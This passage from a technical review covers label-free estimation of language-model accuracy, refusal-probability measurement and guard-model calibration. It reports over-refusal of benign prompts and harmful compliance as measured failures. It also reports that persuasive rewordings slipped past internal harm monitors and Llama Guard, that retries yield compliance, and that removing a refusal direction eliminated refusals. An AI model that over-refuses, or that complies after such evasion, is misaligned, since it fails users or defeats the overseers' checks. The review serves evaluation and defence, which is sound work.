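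ATC failed badly on a third, harder test. Wang, Sui and colleagues (2024), in *Plug-and-Play Performance Estimation for LLM Services without Relying on Labeled Data*, ran five small open models, including Llama-7B and Mistral-7B, on 13 tasks that require written answers. Each prompt contained three worked examples, and they repeated every task with 50 different sets of examples. They fitted ATC thresholds on labelled tasks and averaged the resulting estimates, which were off by an average of 31 to 41 points, depending on the model. Using the model's average score on the labelled tasks as the estimate, without looking at the new task, gave an error of only 6 to 9 points. Labelling 32 examples of the new task reduced the error to 3 to 7 points.

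Wang and colleagues' own method trains a small model to predict performance from the probabilities of the answers and the prompts. The best version for each language model had an error of 4 to 6 points. It had learned from many labelled tasks how these probabilities relate to performance, whereas ATC had only a threshold. The comparison also put ATC at a disadvantage because Wang and colleagues measured performance with the F1 score, while ATC estimates the share of correct answers. But a gap of more than 30 points is too large for this difference to be the whole explanation, and it fits Tu and colleagues' finding that thresholds do not transfer well between tasks.

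### Good ranking, wrong level

Some later work on the scores themselves is encouraging. *Zero-Shot Confidence Estimation for Small LLMs* (Nguyen, 2026) compared average token log-probability with a classifier trained on 1,000 labelled questions to predict, from the question alone, whether a model would answer correctly. It scored both by AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen right answer scores higher than a randomly chosen wrong one, where 0.5 is no better than guessing. On the exam questions used for training, log-probability had an AUROC of 0.68 and the classifier 0.66, averaged over three models of 7 to 8 billion parameters. On trivia questions, the AUROC rose to 0.78 for log-probability and fell to 0.55 for the classifier. The classifier had learned which kinds of exam question were hard, which helped little with trivia.

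An accuracy estimator can be wrong even when confidence ranks every right answer above every wrong one. Suppose the score separating right answers from wrong ones is 0.7 on source data but 0.5 on target data. ATC keeps its threshold at 0.7, so it counts every right answer scoring between 0.5 and 0.7 as a mistake.

In *Calibration Is Not Enough*, Xia, Ulmer and colleagues (2026) compared confidence scores on two sets of factual questions, SciQ (science questions) and PopQA, averaging over 11 language models. The answer's token likelihood had an AUROC of 0.68 on SciQ and 0.84 on PopQA, so it separated right from wrong answers better on PopQA. But its calibration was worse there, with an ECE of 8 points on SciQ and 39 on PopQA. For stated confidence, ECE was 15 points on SciQ and 61 on PopQA. If the error on PopQA is all overconfidence, a developer who fitted DoC to token likelihoods on SciQ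 would overestimate accuracy on PopQA by at least 30 points.

Training an estimator on many kinds of question has not solved this. Khanmohammadi, Miahi and colleagues (2026), in *How Reliable are Confidence Estimators for Large Reasoning Models?*, trained more than ten kinds of estimator on 10,000 questions from ten datasets covering law, medicine, finance, maths and general reasoning. They tested them on six other datasets, with about 350,000 responses from six reasoning models in all. The best AUROC was 0.67 and the best ECE was 14.8 points, and no method achieved both. Elaborate estimators that modelled the structure of the reasoning did not reliably beat simpler ones. With an ECE of 14.8 points, AC could still be off by that much.

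Xia and colleagues also tested whether confidence changes with an answer's meaning. They sampled ten answers to each question, grouped them by meaning, and compared the confidence scores of the largest and smallest groups. Their sensitivity measure is 0 when scores differ no more between the two groups than within the largest one, and a perfect method would reach 1. On SciQ, token likelihood reached 0.17 and stated confidence 0.03. Most of the ten methods tested gave nearly the same confidence to answers that contradicted each other.

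This flaw is serious for anyone deciding whether to trust a particular answer, but it matters less for estimating accuracy over a whole dataset, where only the average has to be right. In a simulation by Xia and colleagues, a score that reflected only the difficulty of each question and ignored the answer had an ECE of only 1 point. The flaw would affect the dataset estimate if, after a shift, a model more often chose the wrong one of several answers to questions of familiar difficulty.

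### Agreement on wrong answers

Agreement was the best calibrated score in Zollo and colleagues' tests, but it can be high when the answer is wrong. In *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?*, Ding (2026) analysed 265,000 answers that 53 people collected from three OpenAI models, sampling each question 50 times. The questions came from GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions with four options, and AIME, a mathematics competition.

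On GPQA, at least 80% of GPT-4.1's samples agreed in 77% of cases, and the majority answer was wrong in 48% of those cases. These errors were often not due to chance, since for 28% of the questions GPT-4.1 was confidently wrong for every person who ran them, even though each person wrote their own prompts. Some of these apparent errors may come from flaws in the answer key, which Ding suspects for a minority of questions.

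Part of the agreement came from the order of the options. When Ding shuffled the options on 48 questions, GPT-4.1 mini's accuracy fell from 50% to 29%, and its majority answer kept the same content in only 35% of cases. Both GPT-4.1 mini and GPT-4.1 chose the letter D less often than chance, regardless of which answer was listed there. The drop in accuracy is uncertain with so few questions, but a model that picks by position will give consistent answers whether or not they are correct.

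Ding's averages allow a direct check of the estimators, with agreement as the confidence score:

| GPT-4.1 | Mean agreement | Majority answer correct | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA | 89% | 48% | 41 points |
| AIME | 46% | 17% | 29 points |

AC would overestimate accuracy by 41 points on GPQA and 29 on AIME. DoC with AIME as source data would estimate 60% for GPQA, which is 12 points too high. For GPT-4.1 mini, the same calculation gives an error of 8 points. DoC removes most of the error here because the model is overconfident on both sets, but an error of 8 or 12 points is still large.

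GPT-4.1 does not reason at length before answering, so these figures may not hold for models that do. Ding also ran a smaller check on Claude models, which do reason internally, with ten samples for each of 48 GPQA questions. When at least 80% of samples agreed, Claude Opus 4.7 was wrong 36% of the time and Claude Sonnet 4.6 20% of the time. Models from different developers also make some of the same mistakes. On 15 questions that both GPT-4.1 and Claude Haiku 4.5 got wrong, they chose the same wrong option on ten, about twice as often as expected by chance. Agreement between two companies' models is therefore weaker evidence that an answer is correct than it would be if their errors were independent.

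### What post-training does to confidence

Much of the overconfidence appears after pre-training, when a model learns to predict text. Post-training then teaches it to follow instructions and give answers that people prefer. In *Your Pre-trained LLM is Secretly an Unsupervised Confidence Calibrator*, Luo, Wang and colleagues (2025) compared pre-trained models with their post-trained versions on multiple-choice questions and found that the post-trained ones were consistently overconfident.

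They also measured Llama-3.1-8B on medical exam questions after successive stages of post-training. Its ECE was 14.9 points after training on example answers. Further training on pairs of preferred and rejected answers raised it to 25.1, and a later stage that rewards verifiably correct answers left it at 25.2. A plausible reason is that pre-training penalises a model for giving the next word too much or too little probability, while later stages mainly reward the choice of answer. The later stages would then do little to penalise a model for putting more probability on its chosen answer, even when that answer is wrong.

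Luo and colleagues use the pre-trained model to correct the post-trained one without labels. Their method, called DACA, works as follows:

1. Run both models on the same unlabelled questions.
2. Keep only the questions on which they choose the same answer.
3. Find the temperature that brings the post-trained model's probabilities closest to those of the pre-trained model on these questions.
4. Apply that temperature to all of the post-trained model's answers.

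The second step matters because the pre-trained model's confidence refers to its own answer. Suppose a question has two options, and the pre-trained model gives 0.6 to the first and 0.4 to the second, but the post-trained model chooses the second. No temperature can lower the post-trained model's confidence in its choice below 0.5, so the closest match to 0.4 is an infinite temperature, which gives both options equal probability. Including many such questions when fitting the temperature would make the post-trained model underconfident on all questions.

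On exam questions in 57 subjects, DACA cut the ECE of Gemma-3-12B-Instruct from 23.7 to 8.6 points, while ordinary temperature scaling with a small labelled set reached 9.7. The pre-trained reference model need not be related to the model being calibrated. With the pre-trained Gemma-3-12B as reference, the ECE of GPT-4o on medical questions fell from 21.2 to 7.0. DACA needs only unlabelled questions, so a developer can run it on target data, which removes the main weakness of temperature scaling on source data. It still relies on the pre-trained model being calibrated on that data. It also assumes that one temperature suits both the questions on which the models agree and those on which they differ, which are probably harder.

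DACA's starting point seems not to hold for models that reason at length. Zollo and colleagues scored the responses of five post-trained Qwen3 models with the matching pre-trained models. On school maths problems, the calibration error was about 40 points when the pre-trained model scored the whole response, 81 when it scored only the final answer, and 4 when confidence was measured by agreement among samples. Averaged over five datasets, the whole-response scores ranked wrong answers above right ones more often than not for every model. Long chains of reasoning are unlike the text a pre-trained model learned to predict, so its probabilities for them are a poor guide to correctness. Zollo and colleagues tested only these raw confidences, without the temperature step, but that step copies the pre-trained model's confidences and so has nothing useful to copy if they are this poor.

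Their own fix replaces the pre-trained model with agreement between sampled answers. For each of several hundred unlabelled questions, the developer samples two answers and records whether they match. One match is weak evidence about a single question, but the match rate over many questions with similar scores estimates how often the model agrees with itself at that score. Isotonic regression, which Humphrey and colleagues used with labels, then converts each score into a match rate. This cut the average ECE of token probabilities over 36 combinations of model and dataset from 19.7 to 6.9 points. A version trained on correctness labels reached 5.1.

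These figures come from questions like the ones used for fitting. When Zollo and colleagues fitted the conversion on one set of maths problems and applied it to the other, ECE was 14.0 points, worse than the 10.1 points for the unconverted probabilities. The developer should therefore refit the conversion on current traffic, which needs no labels.

The conversion is mathematically guaranteed to make the score match the model's rate of agreement with itself, but the guarantee does not cover accuracy. On Ding's GPQA questions, a perfect conversion for GPT-4.1 would have produced an average confidence of roughly 80 to 90% for answers that were right about half the time.

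## Can a model's probability of refusing serve as its confidence?

Agreement among samples was the best calibrated score on questions with known answers, and its direct counterpart for refusals is the refusal probability $r$. One could take the model's confidence to be $r$ when it refuses and $1 - r$ when it answers, so a refusal at $r = 0.9$ and an answer at $r = 0.1$ would both have confidence 0.9. AC, DoC and ATC could then be applied to unlabelled traffic just as they are for an image classifier.

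The estimates are useful only if the developer can measure $r$ and a high $r$ corresponds to requests that the model should refuse under the policy.

### Measuring refusal probability

The direct way to estimate a model's probability of refusing a prompt is to sample many replies and count the refusals. In *Toxicity Detection for Free*, Hu, Piet and colleagues (2024) sampled 100 Llama 2 replies to each of 200 prompts, half of them toxic. They counted a reply as a refusal if it began with one of several stock phrases. Pan and colleagues tested the same kind of count on factual questions, alongside scores such as the model's stated confidence. Only the count's calibration profile matched their own measure of how the model refuses, so an ordinary confidence score may be a poor substitute for counting.

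Estimating the refusal probability by counting refusals takes many samples. If the true probability is 0.99, all 100 replies will be refusals 37% of the time, and the estimate will be exactly 1. Some benign prompts in Hu and colleagues' test seem to have received 100 refusals out of 100, and no cutoff can separate these from toxic prompts with the same count. When they allowed false alarms on 10% of the benign prompts, they detected half the toxic ones by counting refusals. When they allowed false alarms on 1%, they detected none.

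A single sample is even less reliable. In *The Instability of Safety*, Larsen (2025) gave four open models 876 harmful prompts and sampled 20 replies to each, five at each of four temperatures. Depending on the model, 18–28% of the prompts received more than one kind of reply (refusal, partial answer or full answer). A single reply matched the majority of the 20 for 92.4% of prompts, and the majority of three replies matched it for 95%.

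Temperature scaling doesn't change a classifier's decisions, but changing the same parameter $T$ in a model that samples its replies changes its behavior. For example, if a reply can start only as a refusal, with probability 0.9, or as an answer, with probability 0.1, doubling the temperature changes these probabilities to 0.75 and 0.25.

Howard, Su and colleagues (2026), in *Refusal-Gated Decoding*, took the prompts that each of seven models refused when it always chose the most likely next token, then sampled replies to them at a temperature of 2. On average, 91.9% of these replies were still refusals. For 14.5 to 38.2% of the prompts, depending on the model, at least one of ten sampled replies was coherent and did not refuse. A developer therefore has to measure $r$ at the sampling settings that users get.

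Sampling 100 replies to every prompt is too slow for live traffic. The usual shortcut is to add up the probabilities of the tokens that typically start a refusal, such as "Sorry" or "Cannot":

$$r_{\text{first}}(x) = \sum_{t \in \mathcal{R}} P(t \mid x)$$

Here $\mathcal{R}$ is the set of refusal tokens and $P(t \mid x)$ is the probability that the reply to prompt $x$ starts with $t$. The model computes these probabilities anyway, so the score takes almost no extra computation. *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (2024) uses a separate set for each model family. For Google's Gemma 2B the set contains only the token "I", because that model's refusals generally begin with it. The paper presents the score as an efficient substitute for reading the full reply, which it notes is more accurate.

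The shortcut has no sampling error, which helps when few false alarms are allowed. On the same 200 prompts, the raw score for "I" detected 31% of the toxic ones at a 1% false alarm rate, while counting refusals in 100 replies had detected none.

A variant in *Discern Truth from Falsehood* (2026) adds up the probabilities of a list of whole refusal phrases. The probability of a phrase is the product of its token probabilities, so a phrase of five tokens with probability 0.9 each contributes 0.59. The total is too low if the model refuses in words not on the list, and too high if one listed phrase is the beginning of another, because replies that start with the longer phrase are counted twice.

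Developers can also train the model to begin each reply with a token that shows whether it is refusing. In *Refusal Tokens*, Jain, Shrivastava and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned Llama 3 8B on replies that began with a special token marking them as refusals or answers. The softmax value of the refusal token is then a single number for the decision, and the developer chooses a threshold above which the model must refuse. Lowering the threshold produces more refusals without retraining. ATC uses its threshold only to count how many decisions to treat as correct, and leaves the model's behaviour unchanged.

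Jain and colleagues warn that the refusal token's probability may not be well calibrated, so they tried a range of thresholds on labelled prompts. The token also does not guarantee that the model will refuse, and they still had another language model judge whether each reply was a refusal.

### When the opening words mislead

Habibi, Lee and Seif El-Nasr (2026), in *Symbolic Mechanistic Data Attribution*, tested how well the probability of a short opening predicts whether the complete reply is a refusal. They collected and labelled replies from Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct to 11,000 prompts, half harmful and half harmless, and found that the model refused 3,516. They used the log-probability of the three tokens that spell "I can't", which open about 88% of the refusals, as a stand-in for refusal probability. On a balanced sample, this score had an AUROC of 0.764, meaning that a prompt the model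 refused scored higher than one it answered about three times in four.

The scores are also too low for AC and DoC to use as confidences. Habibi and colleagues trained a regression to predict the log-probability from the model's internal features, and the best cutoff between refusals and answers was about −28, a probability below one in a trillion. They say the log-probabilities are low even for prompts the model refuses. This is hard to reconcile with the 88% figure, because a model that usually opens its refusals with "I can't" should give those words a high probability on such prompts. The regression was also weak, predicting refusals on one set of harmful prompts with 67.3% accuracy when always guessing the more common outcome gave 62.6%. ATC needs only the order of the scores, but with an AUROC of 0.764, that order is often wrong.

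Some refusals contain no typical refusal phrase. *Faithful Latent Harm Monitors Work No Better Than the Models Own Behaviour* (2026) examined harmful prompts that a monitor of the model's internal states had flagged, even though the reply's wording and the first-token score suggested that the model had answered. The three models had 45, 218 and 143 such prompts. In a sample of 12, two of the replies were refusals in unexpected words. For example, when asked for statistics to support a demeaning stereotype, Qwen3-8B replied that no credible evidence for it exists. About half of the 12 replies were hedged or cleaned-up answers, and three or four complied fully.

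Partial answers make it unclear which replies count as refusals. Larsen had two language models sort 35,040 replies into refusals, partial answers and full answers, and they agreed on 89%. One labelled 5.6% of the replies as full answers and the other 8.3%. Jain and colleagues compared their automatic judge with their own labels on 150 replies and found 13 errors. In 12 of these, the judge had marked a qualified answer as an answer, although it counted as a refusal under the instructions.

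A model may also apologise and then help, or start to help and then decline the dangerous part two paragraphs later. Habibi and colleagues used a labelling scheme with separate categories for answers with a disclaimer and for selective refusals. A score based on only the first few words would tend to be wrong for both.

For models that reason before they reply, the probability of refusing can also depend on the chain of reasoning. Yamaguchi, Etheridge and Arditi (2025), in *Where Do Reasoning Models Refuse?*, used four open models to sample five chains of reasoning for each of 1,946 prompts, and then five replies from each chain. Replies to the same prompt varied much less within a chain than across chains. On a scale from 0 (refusal) to 1 (full compliance), the standard deviation within a chain was only 0.003 for GPT-OSS-20B.

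In one model trained on DeepSeek-R1's output, the first sentence of reasoning could determine whether the model complied. Yamaguchi and colleagues started the model's reasoning about an identity theft prompt in different ways. The compliance score averaged 0.98 over 15 replies when the first sentence had the model trying to figure out how someone might do this, and 0 when it had someone asking the model how to do it. In GPT-OSS-20B, the outcome usually developed more gradually.

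For these models, refusal probability is an average over all the chains $c$ that the model might produce:

$$r(x) = \sum_{c} P(c \mid x)\,P(\text{refuse} \mid x, c)$$

If half the chains for a prompt lead to a refusal and half to an answer, the true refusal probability is 0.5. But a developer who reads the refusal probability from the first token of the reply, after the reasoning, will see a value near 0 or 1. The model will look almost certain of a decision that another run would reverse half the time. To measure $r$ properly, the developer has to sample many chains, which multiplies the compute needed.

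### A confident decision can be wrong

Suppose a developer overcomes all this and knows $r$ exactly for every request. The average of $r$ over all traffic is the share of requests that the model refuses. The two error rates are also averages:

$$\text{over-refusal rate} = \text{mean of } r \text{ over benign requests}$$

$$\text{harmful compliance rate} = \text{mean of } (1-r) \text{ over harmful requests}$$

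Each average covers a group of requests that the developer can identify only with policy labels, which mark whether the model should refuse. The refusal probability is the chance that it will refuse.

The estimators require that, of the decisions the model makes with probability 0.7, 70% agree with the policy. This requirement is easy to miss because refusal probability is always calibrated in another sense. Among prompts with $r = 0.7$, the model refuses 70% of the time by definition.

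A model receives 10,000 requests, always takes its likelier option, and refuses 600. Each refusal has $r = 0.99$ and each answer has $r = 0.01$, so its confidence is 0.99 throughout. Two different sets of policy labels fit these numbers:

| | Case A | Case B |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful requests | 500 | 1,000 |
| Correct refusals | 475 | 500 |
| Over-refusals | 125 | 100 |
| Correct answers | 9,375 | 8,900 |
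| Harmful compliances | 25 | 500 |
| Harmful compliance rate | 5% | 50% |
| True accuracy | 98.5% | 94% |
| AC estimate | 99% | 99% |
| DoC and ATC estimates | 98.5% | 98.5% |

The last row assumes source data resembling case A, with 98.5% accuracy and the same confidences. With these data, DoC and ATC return the source accuracy, as in the example of the new usage policy. For ATC, this requires scores that vary slightly around 0.99, because no threshold can split identical scores.

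Estimating the two errors separately does not help. If the developer treats $r$ as the probability that a request deserves a refusal, CBPE predicts 94 harmful compliances and 6 over-refusals in both cases. The true counts are 25 and 125 in case A, and 500 and 100 in case B. Class-specific thresholds also fail.

An ordinary classifier can fail like this after a shift, as the impossibility result showed, but its training at least rewards probabilities that match how often each label is correct. A chat model learns to refuse mostly in post-training, which tends to make it overconfident. *Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows* (Reblitz-Richardson, 2026) tracked the open model OLMo-3 through training. By the end of pre-training, the model's internal representation of moral content had formed, but the direction in its activations that governs refusals had only a weak precursor, with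 a cosine similarity of 0.155 to the final version.

Larsen's results show how far consistency and correctness can diverge. All the prompts came from a collection of harmful requests, so the share of refusals is a rough measure of accuracy:

| Model | Average share of replies that match the majority | Share of replies that are refusals |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 12B | 96.5% | 78.5% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 94.4% | 79.3% |
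| Qwen3 8B | 93.8% | 92.5% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 93.8% | 81.3% |

Gemma was the most consistent model and refused the least. If models should refuse every prompt and partial answers counted as failures, AC with consistency as its score would overestimate Gemma's accuracy by 18 points and Qwen3's by about one. Both assumptions are too strict, because the collection includes requests for copyrighted text, on which policies differ. Still, a score that ranks Gemma above Qwen3 on these prompts does not measure compliance with a refusal policy.

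Experiments on models' internal states also suggest that a model can hold information about harm that its refusal probability does not reflect. *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* reports that models have one direction in their activations for how harmful a request is and another for refusing. Pushing a model along the refusal direction tends to make it refuse without changing its judgement of how harmful the request is. When Reblitz-Richardson removed the refusal direction from OLMo-3, its refusal rate fell from 25% to zero, while its accuracy in judging moral scenarios fell only from 75% to 73%.

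### The case for using it anyway

Refusal probability may still track harmfulness well enough on familiar traffic. Hu and colleagues found that Llama 2 was much more likely to refuse toxic prompts than benign ones. Even when it answered a toxic prompt, its refusal probability was often higher than for a benign one. With the best cutoff, the number of refusals in 100 replies classified 80.5% of the balanced set in agreement with human toxicity labels. Agreement with these labels is close to the kind of correctness an estimator needs.

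Reblitz-Richardson offers a partial explanation. In a causal test on OLMo-3, refusals responded to a narrow signal of harm but not to the broader moral content the model used to judge right and wrong. The test used 42 pairs of requests and one model. In a looser check on other models, Llama's refusals did respond to broad moral content.

*Faithful Latent Harm Monitors* also reports that monitors reading the model's internal states detected harm no better than the model's own behaviour did at the same false-alarm rate. Refusal probability may therefore be as good as any signal a developer can easily get from inside the model.

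A developer who accepts this argument would label source data and record how often requests at each refusal probability deserve a refusal, instead of using the raw probability. In case A, 79% of the requests the model refused deserved a refusal, as did 0.27% of those it answered. The developer would then apply these shares to new traffic. The method works as long as the shares stay the same, whatever else changes about the requests.

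In case B the second share is 5.3%, 20 times as high. Jailbreaks would produce this kind of change, because the prompts that people pass on to others are those with a low refusal probability. *Faithful Latent Harm Monitors* tested harmful requests reworded with persuasive arguments. The three models answered 366, 411 and 568 of these requests while neither the internal monitor nor Llama Guard 3, a guard model, raised a flag.

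Users can also retry a prompt. A model that refuses a prompt with probability 0.95 will answer at least once in ten attempts about 40% of the time. The refusal probability is still 0.95 when the model answers, so it can reveal this kind of harmful compliance. A developer who uses $\max(r, 1-r)$ as the confidence would miss it, because that formula gives the probability of the model's usual decision. The confidence should be the probability of the decision the model actually made, which is 0.05 when it answers.

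Several studies test entropy as a signal, since it is high when a model is uncertain about its next token. *Safety Instincts* (2025) compared replies to 1,000 jailbreak attempts on four models and found lower average entropy in refusals than in harmful replies. If models are less certain when they comply harmfully, a threshold on entropy might pick out those replies. But the comparison leaves out harmless answers to harmless requests. A poem or a story has many possible next words, so its entropy can be high too, and a threshold fitted to jailbreaks could count good answers as mistakes.

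Nikolenko, Papucci and colleagues (2026), in *What Intermediate Layers Know*, measured entropy over the prompt, not the reply. Average entropy carried little information about whether a prompt was a jailbreak. The trend in entropy from the first token to the last was more useful, mainly in the middle layers. The signal weakened at the final layer, which produces the probabilities that AC, DoC and ATC use. The researchers counted a detection as correct if it matched the prompt's source, which was either a set of harmful prompts or a set of benign ones. They did not check whether the model complied.

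Semantic entropy, another candidate, is computed by sampling several replies and grouping them by meaning. It is zero when all the replies mean the same and higher when they fall into several groups, so a harmful prompt that drew both refusals and answers would stand out. *Why LLMs Aren't Scientists Yet* (Trehan and Chopra, 2026) describes a paper that AI agents designed and wrote with little human help. That paper, *The Consistency Confound*, reports a negative result for this idea. Its title suggests that the method failed because a well-trained model refuses so consistently that its replies all fall into one group. Reviewers called the failure clear and reproducible, but noted that the paper had tested a single version of the method on few model families.

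A short calculation shows why the measure struggles. If replies are either refusals or answers, and each kind forms one group, the entropy is

$$H(r) = -r\log r - (1-r)\log(1-r)$$

This equals 0.056 at both $r = 0.99$ and $r = 0.01$, so a prompt that the model nearly always refuses gets the same score as one it nearly always answers. The score can identify prompts that the model sometimes refuses and sometimes answers, but it misses every prompt on which the model is consistently wrong.

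### How well calibrated are refusals?

Whether refusals are calibrated depends on what a study counts as correct. In *Do Language Models Know When They'll Refuse?*, Gondil (2026) asked four models released in 2024 and 2025 to predict their own refusals. The test covered 300 requests on ten sensitive topics, from plainly safe to plainly harmful, each in three wordings. A model saw a request, predicted whether it would refuse, and rated its confidence from 1 to 5. It then received the same request in a fresh conversation, and the prediction was correct if it matched what the model did.

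| Model | Correct predictions | ECE (points) | Predictions at top confidence | Correct at top confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 95.7% | 1.7 | 85.4% | 98.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 93.0% | 4.8 | 65.2% | 96.4% |
| GPT-5.2 | 88.9% | 9.5 | 87.0% | 89.8% |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 80.0% | 21.6 | 79.1% | 76.3% |

Sonnet 4.5 predicted its own behaviour very well. Llama was less accurate at top confidence than overall, which implies that it was right about 94% of the time at lower confidence. A confidence threshold would therefore keep Llama's worse predictions. Llama predicted far more refusals than it made, especially on safe requests.

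None of these figures measures whether the refusals were justified. A model that always refuses the question about killing a Python process, and predicts that it will, gets a perfect score. A good forecast of refusals also saves a developer little work, since they can run the model and count the refusals. Gondil suggests sending low-confidence cases to human reviewers. This would catch requests on which the model's behaviour is unpredictable, but would miss those it confidently answers when it should refuse.

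The scores also depend on what counts as a refusal. Gondil counted partial refusals as refusals. When only full refusals counted, GPT-5.2's accuracy fell from 88.9% to 56.8%, while Llama's barely changed.

Gondil also concludes that models are rarely close to evenly split between refusing and answering, because almost no request had a refusal rate between 40 and 60%. But with three wordings per request, the rate can normally be only 0, 33, 67 or 100%, so that range would be nearly empty whatever the models did. Larsen took 20 samples per prompt, which allows a finer measurement. For Llama 3.1 8B, more than half the prompts drew the same kind of reply all 20 times, but for 14.3% the most common kind made up less than 80% of the replies. Larsen counted a result as correct if it matched the model's own majority decision, while Howard and colleagues compared it with the reply the model gives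 when it always picks the most likely token. Both standards therefore count a model as correct when it consistently answers a harmful request.

Muhamed, Ribeiro and colleagues (2025) judged refusals by a standard from outside the model in *RefusalBench*. They altered questions with supporting documents so that some no longer had a reliable answer, for example by adding a contradiction. A refusal counted as correct if the model gave the right reason for refusing. The models also stated their confidence, which was poorly calibrated. ECE ranged from 22.6 to 51.9 points on refusals and from 40.6 to 58.0 points on answers. More than 73% of the predictions came with maximum confidence, although only 40 to 69% were right. These refusals are for lack of information, not for safety, but they are the closest evidence on whether a confident refusal is a correct one.

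The direction of the error can differ between models. *CoRefine* (2026) examined multiple-choice questions that offered refusal as an option and found that the confidence of justified refusals overlapped substantially with that of unjustified ones. DeepSeek-8B was uncertain when it refused, while Qwen3-32B was confident, so a threshold chosen for one would not suit the other.

Safety judgements show similar problems. *SafeConf* (Zhang, Gao and colleagues, 2025) reports that language models are often overconfident when they evaluate safety themselves, and proposes further training to correct this. Over-refusals may be especially hard to recognise. *RISA* (2026) describes a system that inspects a model's reply and decides whether to intervene. The system overturned 28 of Qwen2.5-3B's 72 refusals of benign prompts across two test sets. Across three other sets, it intervened on 134 of the 153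 harmful prompts that the model had not refused. The harmful and benign labels came from the test sets.

### The missing test

No published study appears to have run ATC or DoC on a language model's own refusals. In the nearest work, Wang and colleagues applied ATC to written answers that they could mark against a reference, and Li and colleagues tested their class-specific version on images. The evidence above concerns the components of such an estimate, so the size of the estimation error on refusals is unknown.

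A useful test would need policy labels for the source data and for several kinds of target data, such as requests in other languages, harmless requests in alarming words, and new jailbreaks. Researchers would sample each prompt repeatedly at the settings users get, including any reasoning. They would then compare the estimated rates of over-refusal and harmful compliance with the labelled rates, and with the simple guess that the rates are the same as on the source data. Taking 100 samples for each of 10,000 prompts would require a million replies per model, which is feasible for a small model.

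An easier first attempt could use data like those of Habibi and colleagues, who have 11,000 prompts, each with a label for harm, a label for the model's reply and a score based on the reply's opening words. The model answered 37.3% of the harmful prompts and refused 1.2% of the harmless ones, so its refusal decisions were about 81% accurate. Someone could fit ATC's threshold on 9,200 of the prompts and check its accuracy estimate on the other 1,800, which come from separate collections not used to train the researchers' tools for reading the model's internal features.

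## Do the estimates work on a separate safety classifier?

Many developers run a guard model alongside the chat model to check requests or responses, and the application blocks whatever the guard labels unsafe. This setup is much closer to the one Garg and colleagues designed ATC for, because the guard picks one label from a fixed list and its softmax value can serve as a confidence score.

Most guards are language models whose verdict depends on one token, such as "safe" or "unsafe". Liu and colleagues apply softmax to the logits of only these two tokens. With logits of 3 for "safe" and 1 for "unsafe", the guard labels the text safe with confidence 0.88. This takes one pass through the guard, so the developer avoids the repeated sampling needed to estimate a refusal probability.

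### What the estimate describes

A developer can now run AC, DoC or ATC on the guard's verdicts over unlabelled traffic. The result estimates how often the guard agrees with the policy, not how often the chat model behaves well. If one chat model gives 10 harmful responses in 1,000 and another gives 100, and the guard judges 97% of each model's responses correctly, a perfect estimator would return 97% for both. The share of responses that the guard flags is closer to what the developer wants to know, but the guard's mistakes affect it. Correcting for them requires knowing how often the guard flags harmless responses and how often it misses harmful ones.

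Over-refusals are harder to count because the text of a refusal is harmless, so a guard that checks responses does not flag it. The developer would need the guard's label for the request and a separate check for whether the model refused, and errors in either would distort the count.

The guard's policy may also be narrower than the developer's. In *Safety-Flag* (2026), Yibo Hu ran four guards on six sets of about 200 items each, half of them harmful. ShieldGemma, whose policy covers only four types of harm, missed 50.2% of the harmful items. An estimator calibrated to ShieldGemma's policy would not count most of these misses as errors.

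### Missed harm and over-blocking

A "safe" verdict can be wrong only by letting harm through, and an "unsafe" verdict only by blocking something harmless. CBPE, which adds up calibrated probabilities to fill in a table of outcomes, can therefore estimate the two errors from two separate averages. Suppose a guard judges 10,000 responses:

| Verdict | Responses | Average probability that the verdict is wrong | Expected errors |
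|---|---|---|---|
| Safe | 9,700 | 0.4% | 39 missed harms |
| Unsafe | 300 | 15% | 45 over-blocks |

The guard blocked an expected 255 harmful responses and missed 39, about 13% of the total. It also blocked 45 of about 9,700 harmless responses, or 0.5%.

Sandoval and Topcu (2026), in *Regime-Conditional Verification*, prove that each average equals the true error rate for its verdict if the probabilities within that verdict are calibrated on current traffic. They also show why one calibration for both verdicts can fail. At a given score $u$, let $w$ be the share of items with a "safe" verdict, and let $q_s$ and $q_u$ be the chances that a "safe" and an "unsafe" verdict is right. A single calibration can at best report the mixture

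$$m(u) = w(u)\,q_s(u) + \bigl(1 - w(u)\bigr)\,q_u(u)$$

For example, suppose 90% of the items at some score have "safe" verdicts, and that at this score "safe" verdicts are right 99% of the time and "unsafe" verdicts 80%. The single calibration gives both an accuracy of 97.1%, which is correct on average, and therefore an error rate of 2.9%. The true error rate is 1% for passed items and 20% for blocked ones, so the estimate of missed harm is nearly three times the true rate.

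Calibration for each verdict also fails when the share of harmful traffic changes. In Hu's balanced test, WildGuard flagged 13.1% of the harmless items and missed 10.9% of the harmful ones, so about 87% of its "unsafe" verdicts were right. With the same error rates and 1% harmful traffic, about 6% would be right. The false-alarm rate on everyday requests is probably lower than on these benchmarks, some of which contain harmless requests that look dangerous. Still, a developer who calibrated "unsafe" verdicts on a balanced test set would badly underestimate over-blocking.

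### ATC on toxic comments

The one classifier of harmful text in Garg and colleagues' testbed was DistilBERT, fine-tuned to label online comments as toxic or not. They tested it on 18 target sets defined by whether a comment mentions particular demographic identities, such as women or Muslims. The average estimation error was 7.14 points for ATC, 10.99 for DoC, 11.03 for AC and 16.65 for disagreement between two networks. Without temperature scaling, DoC's error rose to 13.31 and AC's to 16.76. ATC's error stayed the same, as it must with two labels.

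ATC did best, but its seven-point error is large for a moderation classifier. If the true error rate were 10%, an estimate that far off would be about 3% or 17%. ATC's advantage over DoC may not hold either, since Lu and colleagues found the opposite order on the same dataset. DistilBERT is also far smaller than current guard models, and it judged single comments, not conversations with a chatbot.

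### How well calibrated are guard models?

Liu and colleagues tested nine guard models on 12 datasets in 2024. WildGuard had the lowest average ECE on prompts, at 14.4 points, and MD-Judge had the lowest on responses, at 11.4. ECE varied widely between datasets. WildGuard's was 4.4 points on one set of prompts and 33.8 on another, and the original Llama Guard's ranged from 9.0 to 68.1. On one of the prompt sets, Llama Guard, Llama Guard 3 and WildGuard made most of their predictions with confidence above 90%.

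On jailbreak prompts, WildGuard was usually right but gave its verdicts low confidence. It had an F1 score of 92.8% and an ECE of 34.9 points. That F1 score means that at most 13.4% of the verdicts were wrong. Overconfidence can add no more to the ECE than the error rate, because confidence can't exceed 1, so at least 21.5 of the 34.9 points must come from underconfidence.
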